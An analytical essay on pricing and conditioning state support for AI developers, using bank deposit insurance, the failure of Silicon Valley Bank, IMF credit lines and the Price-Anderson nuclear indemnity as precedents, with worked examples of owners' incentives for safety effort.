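Much of a bank's value is in loans, which remain when the managers leave. A developer's data centres and existing models would also remain, but its ability to build the next model depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom rivals would hire at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A government that made a popular founder's removal a condition of a rescue could drive out the researchers who account for much of the value it was paying to save.

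Founders may still fear dismissal more than any other penalty. They hold control because they value it, and Mücke and colleagues found that managers worked to avoid having even two outside directors. But the state needs the legal means to dismiss a founder. Wagoner's company had scattered shareholders and was about to run out of money. A founder with a majority of the votes could refuse to go and dare the state to let the company fail.

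For the same reason, dilution has to reduce voting power as well as ownership. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company in shares that carry ten votes each, while all other shares carry one, giving the founder about 53 percent of the votes. If the state takes two thirds of the company in non-voting shares, like the preferred stock it took in the banks, the founder's stake drops to 3.3 percent but the founder keeps the voting majority. Someone who controls a company but owns almost none of it has a strong incentive to gamble with it. If the state's shares carry one vote each, the founder's share of the votes falls to about 26 percent.

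Outside investors are the easiest to penalise, since their money is already in the company and can't be withdrawn. It is hardest to penalise employees, because many also hold shares and dilution would give them a reason to leave. The state could wipe out the old shares and issue new ones to staff who stay, much as companies coming out of bankruptcy often do for their managers. This would weaken the deterrent for employees, including any who had argued against a safety measure, but the rescue would still give owners little protection.

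Clawback suits AI developers better than its record in 2009 suggests. Founders and early employees can sell shares long before anything goes wrong, and later dilution would not recover that money. Clawback could recover some of it, but only if the original pay or share-sale agreements included a clause allowing it, because the AIG bonuses showed how hard it is to take back pay promised in an ordinary contract. Pay caps look like a poor choice because they did little to punish past conduct at the banks, and at a developer they would drive out the people with the most offers elsewhere.

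Terms that let the government steer a company could do more after a rescue than before one. SAN describes two recent American examples outside AI. The government may buy another 5 percent of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip manufacturing, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the government veto plant closures. A similar veto over an AI developer's riskiest decisions would leave the staff's shareholdings intact. Before a rescue, it would deter a founder only to the extent that the founder dreaded having to ask permission.

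State ownership is not a penalty in itself. In mid-2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the federal government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $43 billion, and Altman wanted every American developer to do the same. In the worked example, a 5 percent stake would lower the owners' cover from 60 to 57 percent, which is still far too high to make safety effort worthwhile. The government would also stand to lose nearly $43 billion if OpenAI collapsed, so the owners might reasonably conclude that a rescue had become more likely.

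## Risk-priced insurance and supervisory ratings as gates to support

Penalty terms apply only after a firm has failed. Deposit insurance gives a bank continuous state support, so the state can charge for it and adjust the charge while the bank is still healthy. In the United States, the price of this insurance and a bank's access to emergency loans both depend partly on how well examiners think the bank is run. Bank regulators have long applied such ex ante conditions.

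The insurance repays depositors rather than owners, but the owners benefit from the cheap funding that comes with it.

### Why riskier banks get more from the insurance

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated deposit insurance as a put option. If a bank's assets fall below what it owes depositors, the owners can walk away and leave the insurer to cover the shortfall. In effect, they have a right to sell the assets to the insurer at a price equal to the deposits.

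Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes insured depositors 90. It can choose among three investments, each with two equally likely results that average 100.

| Assets end up at | Insurer pays, on average | Owners keep, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or 105 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 or 120 | 5 | 15 |
| 60 or 140 | 15 | 25 |

The riskier investments create no extra value. Everything the owners gain from them comes from the insurer.

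Merton valued the guarantee with the option-pricing formula that Black and Scholes had published in 1973. Write *V* for the value of the assets, *B* for the present value of the deposits and *v* for the volatility of the assets over the life of the guarantee. The insurance is then worth:

*B* × N(ln(*B*/*V*)/*v* + *v*/2) − *V* × N(ln(*B*/*V*)/*v* − *v*/2)

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution. For a bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 90, the guarantee is worth about 0.03 if volatility is 5 percent, 0.7 if it is 10 percent and 3.6 if it is 20 percent. If every bank pays the same premium, the riskiest banks get a far more valuable guarantee for the same price.

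### A fair premium in the worked example

The same idea applies to the developer in the first worked example, whose owners are certain the state would cover 60 of the 100 they stand to lose. If the state charged for that cover in advance, a fair premium would be 6 for a careless developer, which has a 10 percent chance of collecting the 60, and 3 for a careful one, which has a 5 percent chance.

The safety effort already saved the owners 2, because they still bear 40 of the loss, and it now saves them another 3 in premium. The total of 5 equals what they would save if they expected no support. It exceeds the effort's cost of 4, so the owners make the effort again, and the state breaks even.

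A flat premium would not achieve this. If the state charged every developer 4.5, the effort would still save the owners only 2. The premium has to fall by at least 2 when the developer makes the effort, which is two thirds of the true difference in risk, so it doesn't have to be perfectly fair. Because the premium reflects only the cover that the owners receive, it gives them no reason to consider the 900 of harm to outsiders.

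### When the bank knows more than the insurer

This assumes that the insurer can tell which firm is careful. If it has to ask the firms, the careless one will claim to be careful and pay 3 instead of 6.

An insurer can try to get firms to reveal how risky they are through their choices, for example by offering a lower premium to banks that put in more of their own capital. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992), in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, show that in a competitive, deregulated market such an offer cannot both price risk fairly and keep banks honest about their risk, unless the state subsidises deposits or the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy. Roughly, fair pricing and competition leave banks no profit on deposits, so a risky bank loses nothing by copying a safe bank's mix of deposits and capital. Chan and colleagues find that other ways of sorting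 banks by risk fail too.

Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, reply that fair pricing is possible when banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits. But they consider it undesirable because of adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract the riskiest customers when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. The best premiums in their model balance the costs of adverse selection against those of unfair competition between banks.

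Both papers concern an insurer that can't directly observe a bank's risk. A state can reduce that problem by sending in examiners, as the American system does.

### Premiums in the United States

For almost sixty years, every insured American bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance. After the bank failures of the 1980s, the 1991 law that made regulators vote on bank rescues also required the FDIC to base premiums on risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the grid of nine classes that followed in 1993. A bank's class depended on its capital and its supervisory rating, a confidential grade from examiners on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things examiners judge: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

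The FDIC used supervisory ratings because examiners learn things about a bank that its accounts don't show. It also used capital ratios because, though less informative, they are more objective, and a weak bank could quickly earn a lower premium by improving them.

The safest banks paid premiums of 23 cents per $100 of deposits, and the riskiest paid 31 cents. A bank that could earn an extra percentage point of interest by lending to riskier customers would gain up to $1 on every $100 it lent, while its premium would rise by at most 8 cents per $100 of deposits. The FDIC knew the range of premiums was too narrow to reflect the differences in risk. But it had to rebuild its insurance fund, most of the money had to come from the many healthy banks, and large charges might have pushed weak banks into failure. It also considered a lower-premium class for banks that posed minimal risk. Most of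 the 108 letters it received supported the idea, but their writers disagreed about which banks should qualify.

Once the fund reached its target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits, the law stopped the FDIC from charging banks that were well capitalised and highly rated. More than 95 percent of banks paid nothing for almost ten years, until Congress changed the law in 2006. The FDIC therefore could not charge a bank that only just qualified for the best class more than an excellent one, although a bank that fell out of that class still had to pay premiums.

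From 2007, the riskiest banks paid premiums of 43 cents per $100 of deposits and the safest paid between 5 and 7 cents, according to the FDIC's published schedules. In early 2009, as bank failures mounted, the FDIC raised every rate by 7 cents. The increase brought in money but didn't change the reward for being safe, because the gap between the highest and lowest rates stayed the same.

### Capital thresholds and emergency loans

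The 1991 law also tried to limit forbearance, an authority's choice not to enforce a rule or condition that has been broken. Under "prompt corrective action", supervisors must take stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. In 1992 a bank needed total capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets to count as well capitalised, and below 8 percent it was undercapitalised. Two other ratios had their own thresholds. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or hand it to a receiver.

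The same law restricted the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks. Todd (1992), in *FDICIA's Discount Window Provisions*, reports a congressional finding that about 500 banks received extended loans between 1985 and 1990, and that roughly 90 percent of them failed in that period. Under the new rules, an undercapitalised bank could borrow for no more than 60 days in any 120, and a critically undercapitalised one for five days. If the Federal Reserve lent to the latter for longer, it had to compensate the FDIC for part of any extra loss.

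These limits had exceptions. An undercapitalised bank could borrow for longer if its main supervisor or the Fed's chairman certified in writing that it was viable. The FDIC could protect uninsured creditors if two thirds of its own board and two thirds of the Fed's board recommended it, and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, agreed that doing so would prevent serious economic harm. The law then required the FDIC to recover the cost through a special charge on other insured banks.

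Since 2003, ratings have also affected access to the discount window. A bank with a composite rating of 1, 2 or 3 and adequate capital can normally borrow at the standard rate with little review. Weaker banks usually have to apply for loans that cost half a percentage point more and involve closer scrutiny.

### Did banks become safer?

The clearest evidence on premiums comes from the mid-1990s, when two funds insured American deposits. In 1996 members of the main bank fund paid between 0 and 27 cents, while most members of the savings-association fund still paid 23 to 31 cents under the old schedule. A bank in the first group could therefore save up to 27 cents by being safe, compared with 8 cents in the second. *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard* uses this difference in timing to compare similar firms. Those with more to gain from becoming or staying safe were more likely to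 do so. Firms also exploited the gap between the two schedules (regulatory arbitrage), so some of their response to the premiums was unrelated to safety.

The evidence on the 1991 law as a whole is weaker. Armen Hovakimian and Edward Kane used Merton's approach to estimate how much extra value American banks got from their insurance when they took more risk between 1985 and 1994. They found that banks were still shifting risk to the insurer, and that the law had improved control over this but had not made it complete. *Risk-Shifting Behavior at Commercial Banks* calls the wider evidence mixed. The capital thresholds are especially hard to assess because they applied to every bank at once, which left no similar banks for comparison, and because they took effect as the economy was recovering.

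An insurer can reward only what it measures when setting a premium. In one assessment period, 28 banks paid lower premiums because their reported capital ratios put them in the best group, although examiners judged their capital to be weaker.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion in 2017 to $217 billion in March 2022, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By the end of 2022, more than 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. SVB had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than it had paid, a loss nearly equal to its $15.5 billion of capital. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital calculations,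 so it never came near the thresholds for prompt corrective action.

Its ratings were slow to change as well.

| Rating issued | Overall | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review of SVB's failure, shows why. Examiners had criticised SVB's risk management since 2018, but they kept its management rating at 2 because profits were strong and nothing had yet gone wrong. In late 2021 a larger, more experienced team took over and found basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for a shortage of cash. The team considered a downgrade but was reluctant to reverse a rating only seven months old without more evidence. Staff in Washington waived that year's rating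 while the team gathered that evidence, and the downgrade came nine months later.

By November 2022 examiners had also decided to cut the rating for market risk to 3. The Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter sent to SVB's chief executive that month, said the new ratings would arrive in the first quarter of 2023 so that the bank and its parent company could receive theirs together. SVB failed before the ratings were sent. The examiners had put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

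Others at the Fed had seen the danger. According to *Additional Topics*, another part of the Federal Reserve's review, an internal report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. On 14 February 2023 staff briefed the Fed's governors on such banks, for information only, and used SVB as an example.

SVB also changed how it measured its own risk. In August 2022 its stress test showed that it would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October it adopted new assumptions that reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion. It had already made a similar change to its model of interest-rate risk. Neither revision made the bank safer, though the Fed's review could not establish what managers intended by the October changes.

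Because ratings are confidential, the August downgrade gave depositors no warning. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that Fed officials considered removing SVB's chief executive from the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco but kept him on to avoid revealing the downgrade. Publishing a bad rating might have started the run that supervisors wanted to avoid, but because the rating was secret, lenders could not respond to it while the bank still had time to change.

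Customers withdrew $42 billion from SVB on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day. SVB's supervisory rating of 3 would not normally have kept it out of the discount window, but it had pledged few assets there, had never made a test transaction and couldn't transfer its bonds fast enough. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed mismanagement, but admitted that its own supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action".

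Two days after the closure, officials used the exception in the 1991 law to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York. SVB's shareholders, like Continental's, got no such protection, and its senior managers lost their jobs. The large depositors, who had the most reason to watch the bank, lost nothing. The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost its fund $20 billion, then lowered the estimate to $16.1 billion.

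The Fed also began to offer banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds, which it valued at face value rather than market price. If a bond with a face value of 100 had fallen to 80, a bank could still borrow 100 against it, 20 more than it was worth. If the bank had chosen a bond that would mature soon, and its price had fallen only to 98, the bank gained just 2. All borrowers on a given day paid the same interest rate. The scheme therefore gave the most help to banks that had taken the most interest-rate risk, whereas a risk-based premium would charge those banks more. It may still have been the right decision that weekend, when officials feared further runs, but banks can see from it that the terms of support can improve just when the risks they took lead to losses.

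### Changes to the ratings since SVB

American regulators are changing what the ratings measure. In November 2025 the Fed revised its ratings for large banking groups to focus on material financial risk rather than processes. The FFIEC, the council through which federal and state bank supervisors agree on common standards, proposed similar changes to CAMELS on 19 May 2026 in *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (2026), with comments due by 17 August. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) suggests that changes made through the FFIEC may last longer than those made by a single agency, although the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that regulators appeared split over the proposal.

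The proposal would end the special consideration that examiners now give the management rating when they decide a bank's overall rating. Examiners could generally give a management rating of 3 or worse only if the bank's risk-management practices produce material financial risk, according to Forvis Mazars' *FFIEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of CAMELS Framework* (2026). A separate proposal from the FDIC and the agency that supervises national banks would limit a common type of formal criticism to similar risks or substantive breaches of the law. The two agencies had not finalised it by June, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

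SVB's record partly supports both sides of this debate. Its only overall downgrade was based on weak management while its financial results still looked satisfactory, and the proposed definition would have made that downgrade harder to justify. But the Fed's inspector general found that the examiners of larger banks tended to focus on risk-management processes and paid too little attention to how rising interest rates affected SVB's bonds. The new approach would improve on the old one only if examiners recognised financial risks sooner than they did in 2022.

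### Pricing support for AI developers

Insurers need data on past failures to set premiums according to risk. The FDIC drew on hundreds of bank failures when it revised its prices for large banks in 2011 and for small ones in 2016. Suppose that, as in the worked example, careless developers have a 10 percent chance of failing each year and careful ones have a 5 percent chance. By the usual statistical standards, an insurer would need about 430 developer-years of data on each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With five developers, collecting that much data would take more than 170 years, and the technology would change every year.

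Merton's method can avoid this problem because it uses the volatility of a firm's assets instead of a history of failures. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. Nobody had tried to price insurance for them before. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, their price could help a state estimate the risk of a bad investment, such as building too many data centres. It would be much less useful for estimating the risk of an accident, which investors have little means of judging, and it would already reflect any rescue they expected.

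A risk-based premium also requires a measure of risk. Bank capital is an imperfect one, but both sides know how to calculate it. There is no equivalent measure of a developer's safety, and a developer whose premium fell with good test results would have as much reason to adjust the tests as SVB had to adjust its models.

Examiners would also need access to developers, and even good access may not be enough. The Fed's examiners had a legal right to inspect SVB, a dedicated team and access to the bank's own stress tests. Yet they took eleven months to deliver a rating they began work on in September 2021, and an AI developer can release several models in that time.

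A state could set its charges without estimating the chance of failure. It could charge a developer more for support if the developer refused inspection or lacked a specific precaution, much as a fire insurer charges more for a building without sprinklers. In the worked example, any surcharge above 2 would make the safety effort worthwhile for the developer, even if it didn't match the true difference in risk, provided the precaution worked and inspectors could tell whether it was in place.

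## Qualifying before the crisis or promising reform during it: the IMF's two kinds of condition

With a surcharge, a careless firm pays more for support but still gets it. A stricter scheme would offer support only to firms that had already shown they were careful. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, has offered countries credit on this basis since 1999, but it still makes most of its loans the older way, in return for promises of reform.

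### Promises and track records

Under the IMF's usual conditionality, a government in trouble agrees to a list of reforms and receives its loan in instalments as it carries them out. These conditions are ex post, meaning that the government agrees to them once the crisis has begun. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) describes three kinds. Prior actions are changes a government must make before the first payment. Performance criteria, by far the most common kind, are targets it must meet to receive further payments, such as a limit on the budget deficit. Structural benchmarks are reforms such as passing a banking law, and missing one does not automatically stop the payments.

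Prequalification is an ex ante condition. The IMF examines a country's policies while the country is doing well. If the policies are sound, the IMF gives the country a credit line it can draw on later without promising anything more.

In *A Theory of International Crisis Lending and IMF Conditionality*, Jeanne, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2008) set out when each kind of condition reduces moral hazard. In their model, the usual conditions commit a government to dealing with a crisis once it has begun, which helps bring private lenders back and ensures that the IMF is repaid. Moral hazard can still arise if a crisis may spread to other countries, whose losses the government has no reason to count, or if the government cares less about the cost of a crisis than its own citizens would want. In both cases, the IMF can avoid moral hazard by lending only to governments that have tried to prevent a crisis.

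Jeanne and Zettelmeyer (2001) had already argued that the large rescues of the 1990s endangered the borrowing countries' own taxpayers, not other countries as critics feared. The rescues cost other countries little or nothing, because a loan that is repaid in full, at an interest rate that reflects the risk, does not shift the borrower's losses to anyone else. But the borrowing government could use the money to prolong bad policies and leave its taxpayers to repay it. Both situations in the 2008 model could easily apply to an AI developer, since its accidents could harm outsiders and its managers might worry less about a collapse than its investors do.

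Chami, Sharma and Shim (2004) also favour agreeing terms early. In their model, a loan contract signed before any trouble is more likely to make countries work to avoid a crisis than one signed afterwards. *IMF-Supported Programs and Crisis Prevention* is more favourable to ordinary lending. In its model, the IMF's money encourages stronger policies, even though a borrower could treat it as a substitute for reform, since either makes the borrower less likely to run out of cash. However, the government receives the money as part of a programme negotiated with the IMF, so the result does not support unconditional help.

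### Refusing only the careless

In the first worked example, effort costs the owners 4 and cuts their chance of losing 100 from 10 percent to 5 percent, and state support covers 60 percent of the loss. Suppose a developer now qualifies for support only if it makes the effort. Owners who make the effort pay 4 and have a 5 percent chance of losing 40, so their expected cost is 6.

Careless owners save the 4 but have a 10 percent chance of failure. They then lose 100 if the state enforces the condition and 40 if it gives in. Write *h* for the enforcement probability, the chance that the state really does refuse a firm that broke the condition. The careless owners' expected cost is:

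10% × (40 + 60 × *h*) = 4 + 6 × *h*

This exceeds 6 once *h* is above one third. Under constructive ambiguity, the state had to refuse support after two thirds of all failures, including those of careful firms that were unlucky. With a qualifying condition, owners need only believe that it would refuse a third of the firms that broke the rules. Effort is worth more to them because it now secures state support as well as reducing the risk of failure.

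The table compares the two policies when each is just strict enough to keep owners careful. As before, a collapse costs the public 50 and a rescue costs it 20.

| | Effort cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5% | Effort cuts it from 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: share of all failures refused | 67% | 17% |
| Qualification: share of non-qualifiers' failures refused | 33% | 13% |
| Ambiguity: expected cost to the public | 2.0 | 0.5 |
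| Qualification: expected cost to the public | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 in the second column equals the loss from falsely promising never to rescue anyone. But the state doesn't have to deceive anyone when it uses qualification, because it always intended to rescue careful firms.

Time inconsistency remains under a qualification rule, because the state is still tempted to rescue a failing firm that never qualified. If every firm qualifies, the state never gets a chance to show that it would refuse to rescue one that hadn't.

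Mistakes in the test also raise the threshold. If the state wrongly fails one in five careful firms and wrongly passes one in five careless ones, *h* has to be nearly one half.

### Three credit lines

The IMF's first attempt at prequalification was the Contingent Credit Line, which it created in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The line expired in 2003 without any country having used it. Governments worried that applying would look like an admission of trouble, the same stigma that American officials tried to avoid when they gave nine large banks capital together in 2008. They also worried that losing eligibility later would look even worse. The money wasn't certain either, because a country in crisis would have had to pass another review before drawing most of it. Countries strong enough to qualify saw little reason to take these risks.

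The Flexible Credit Line, which replaced it in March 2009, dealt with the last of these problems. A country can draw the whole amount at any time during an arrangement of one or two years. The IMF (2025) justifies such large access "with no ongoing conditions" on the grounds that the countries that qualify have very strong records. The qualification criteria cover foreign debts, access to private lenders, currency reserves, public finances, inflation, the health and supervision of banks, and the quality of official data. In a two-year arrangement, the IMF checks after one year whether the country still qualifies.

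Mexico has had a Flexible Credit Line since the facility began. The IMF approved Mexico's eleventh in November 2025, for about $24 billion, down from about $88 billion in 2017 (IMF, 2025). Mexico pays a commission to keep the line open and more if it draws on it (Mexico Business News, *IMF Cuts Mexico's Flexible Credit Line to US$24 Billion*). Chile received its fourth line since 2020 in August 2026, worth $11.8 billion (LatinNews, *IMF approves credit line for Chile*, 2026). Morocco and Costa Rica also have lines (Banco de la República, Colombia's central bank, *Flexible Credit Line by the International Monetary Fund*). Peru let its line expire in May 2024.

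Countries have mostly kept these lines as insurance. Colombia was the first to draw on one, as GlobalCapital's *Colombia becomes first to draw IMF FCL, could shun bonds* reported. It borrowed $5.4 billion during the pandemic, after the IMF raised its limit to $17.2 billion in September 2020.

The Precautionary and Liquidity Line is for countries that fall just short of qualifying for the Flexible Credit Line. Reichmann and de Resende, in a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, describe its intended users as countries with sound policies that still have some weaknesses and may already need money. The IMF reviews them more often and may attach some conditions. Morocco used this line for years before it qualified for the Flexible Credit Line, and Panama and Jamaica have used it too. Governments told Reichmann and de Resende that both lines worked as a "seal of approval" and largely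 avoided the stigma of other IMF loans. Those governments had chosen to apply, so their view may not be representative.

### Colombia loses its line

A qualifying condition deters carelessness only if countries can lose their qualification. Colombia's experience in 2025 is the best recent test.

In April 2024 the IMF approved a two-year flexible credit line for Colombia worth about $8.1 billion, with a review due halfway through. Colombia's public finances worsened over the following year. *IMF suspends Colombia's flexible credit line amid fiscal concerns* (Aranguren Hernández, 2025) reports that the central government's deficit reached 6.7 percent of GDP in 2024, above official targets, and helped push public debt to 61.3 percent. The finance minister resigned after three months in the job amid clashes over budget cuts. IMF staff visited Bogotá in February and April, but Campos and Bocanegra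 of Reuters reported that Colombia did not complete the annual economic assessment required before the review.

The arrangement's halfway point passed on 26 April 2025. The IMF (2025) said that Colombia's continued qualification now depended on completing both the assessment and the review. Finance Colombia reported that the nominal limit stayed at $8.1 billion, but Colombia could not draw any of it. The IMF finished its assessment on 29 September and criticised the state of the budget. According to Banco de la República's *Cancellation of the Flexible Credit Line with the International Monetary Fund*, the suspension would have lasted until the arrangement expired. Colombia cancelled the line from 1 October, which LatinNews called "more a formality".

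Aranguren Hernández reports that the suspension triggered a sharp drop in Colombian bonds, but investors may also have been reacting to months of bad news about the budget. No run on the currency followed. The central bank cut its interest rate in late April, which it would have been unlikely to do if money had been leaving the country rapidly, and then held the rate until October. By then Colombia had reserves of $65.5 billion, about eight times the value of the credit line, according to Colombia Reports' *Colombia withdraws from IMF flexible credit line agreement* (2025).

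The IMF therefore enforced its condition, but by leaving a review unfinished, and it never announced that Colombia had failed to qualify. Refusing was also fairly easy, because Colombia did not need the money and nothing suggested that its neighbours would suffer. The case therefore offers little evidence about *h*, which in the worked example is the chance of a refusal when the firm is already failing. A state that can suspend a healthy firm's eligibility may still rescue that firm two years later.

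### How losing a credit line can start a run

Suppose a country owes foreign lenders 30 in the coming year and has reserves of 25 and an IMF credit line of 10. With 35 available, it can repay every lender, so none has a reason to rush. If the IMF withdraws the line, the country has only 25, and the last lenders to ask would not be paid in full. Each lender then has a reason to ask first, even though the country's debts and policies have not changed.

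The announcement may also lead lenders to assume that IMF staff have seen something in the country's accounts that outsiders have not. A country with low reserves could lose its credit line and its lenders' confidence on the same day, and so fall into the crisis that the credit line was meant to prevent.

This danger gives the IMF a reason to go easy on a country that would be badly hurt by losing its credit line, which makes enforcement less likely. The problem of time inconsistency therefore arises well before the IMF has to decide on a rescue. American bank examiners faced a similar choice over Silicon Valley Bank, but they kept its downgrade secret. The IMF can't do the same when it withdraws a credit line, because the line is public.

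Shrinking the credit line in stages is safer. Mexico reduced its line by almost three quarters over eight years and calls this a "gradual and orderly exit strategy". Chile also plans to leave gradually, at a pace that depends on the risks abroad. But both governments chose to leave while the IMF still approved of their policies. A country whose policies are getting worse may not have eight years to withdraw, and a slow withdrawal would leave it insured while it took more risks.

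An AI developer that borrowed heavily against a promise of state support could face the same kind of run if it failed a safety check and lost its eligibility. The state could limit the damage by keeping its existing guarantees and refusing new ones. Existing lenders would then have no new reason to withdraw their money, but the developer would find it harder to borrow for its next data centre. This would weaken the penalty, so the threat would work only if the developer valued future support highly.

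### Softer enforcement for useful countries

The IMF's usual lending offers much better evidence on whether an authority enforces its conditions, because it involves far more countries and many of them break their promises. When a government misses its targets, the IMF usually stops paying automatically. Its Executive Board, on which the largest donor countries have the most votes, then decides when payments resume and may relax the targets. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone, 2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long each country went without IMF payments.

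The IMF resumed suspended loans sooner for countries with close ties to major donors. Membership of the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currencies France guarantees, shortened a suspension by almost 17 months on Stone's best estimate, and by at least six months with 95 percent confidence. Membership of the Commonwealth shortened it by about a year, but that estimate is very imprecise, ranging from two weeks to two years. Countries that voted most like France at the United Nations waited at least seven months less than those that voted least like it. Going from the lowest to the highest level of American aid cut the average suspension from almost 24 months to less than six.

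Stone explains this as time inconsistency. Donors want the IMF to be strict in general, but in a particular case they may fear destabilising an ally. If he is right, favoured countries should also break their promises more often, because they have less to fear. Stone did find that countries receiving more American aid had their programmes suspended sooner. Egypt, at the height of its aid, stayed in good standing for at least nine months less than a country that received none. Estimates for countries close to France mostly showed the same pattern but were too imprecise to be strong evidence, and Commonwealth members did not show it.

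Stone found that enforcement was weakest in the countries donors care about most. This contradicts an older theory from Roland Vaubel, who attributed weak enforcement to the IMF's staff needing to keep lending to justify their budgets. On his theory, enforcement should be strictest in those countries, because donors watch them closely. *IMF concern for reputation and conditional lending failure* mentions another possible explanation, "defensive lending", in which the IMF keeps lending to countries whose default would cost it a lot of money. Stone's results do not fit this especially well either, since countries with a larger financial stake in the IMF did not have shorter suspensions.

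One weakness of the aid result is that the comparison between the highest and lowest levels of aid is largely a comparison between Egypt and everyone else. African countries received $32 million in American aid on average, while Egypt, which was unusual in many ways, received about $2 billion in the early 1990s. Aid may also directly worsen governments' policies, although Stone replies that aid from France, Britain and other rich countries had no such effect.

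Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland wanted a measure of political importance that has less to do with a country's economy. They chose temporary membership of the UN Security Council, because many regions fill their seats by rotation and no country can serve two terms in a row. Donors want these countries' votes, but mostly for only two years. Their earlier paper, *Global Horse Trading* (2008), covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to be in an IMF programme.

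The 2013 paper counts the conditions in up to 314 programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Programmes had about eight conditions on average, and those of Security Council members had roughly two and a half fewer, or about 30 percent. This estimate compares each country with itself at other times and controls for loan size and American aid. Kenya's programme during its 1997–1998 Council term averaged two conditions a quarter, compared with between 3.75 and 5.25 in its other programmes. During that term, Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions.

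Counting conditions doesn't measure how demanding they are, since one tough budget target may matter more than five minor ones. Council members' conditions also covered about as many policy areas as other countries', although their performance criteria covered fewer. Some of the results disappear when Dreher and colleagues restrict the sample to countries with complete data. Council membership isn't random either, because large countries such as Brazil win seats more often in some regions. Still, the two research teams reached similar conclusions using different data and different measures of importance. *The International Monetary Fund* (Steinwand and Stone, 2007), a review of the quantitative research, also found substantial evidence of political influence at every stage of IMF lending.

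These studies describe two ways a condition can fail. Security Council members had fewer conditions to meet, which is like setting a safety test that a careless developer can pass. Favoured borrowers in Africa faced too short a penalty. As a rough illustration, if 24 months without money counts as full enforcement, six months counts as a quarter. That makes *h* one quarter, below the one third needed in the worked example, so the favoured firm would stop making the effort while firms without connections carried on.

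Prequalification might resist this pressure better, because the IMF judges a country in calm times against published criteria. But the same Executive Board approves the credit lines, and too few countries have held one for anyone to test whether political allies qualify more easily. Stone proposes giving the IMF more independence from its donors. A state that regarded an AI developer as a strategic asset would similarly need to hand the decision to a body that did not share its interest in keeping the developer strong.

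## Nuclear indemnity under the Price-Anderson Act: protection tied to a licence

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate civilian reactors. The NRC therefore has roughly the independence from interested parties that Stone wanted for the IMF. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protects owners who hold an NRC licence by capping what they can owe the public after an accident. Trout has studied the Act as a precedent for AI.

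### The bargain and its layers

In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for only about $60 million, and a bad accident could have cost more than a utility was worth. Congress capped liability at $560 million per accident and promised $500 million of that from public funds. In return, the owner had to hold a licence and buy the private insurance. In 1975 Congress added a shared pool of pledges from reactor owners, which had replaced the government's share for large reactors by the early 1980s.

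The table gives the current layers for reactors of at least 100 megawatts. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
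| Retrospective premiums | all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | the same reactors, up to $7.9 million each | about $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

Owners pay a retrospective premium only after an accident, whoever caused it. If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million. Owners would pay the other $4.5 billion, split equally at about $47 million per reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

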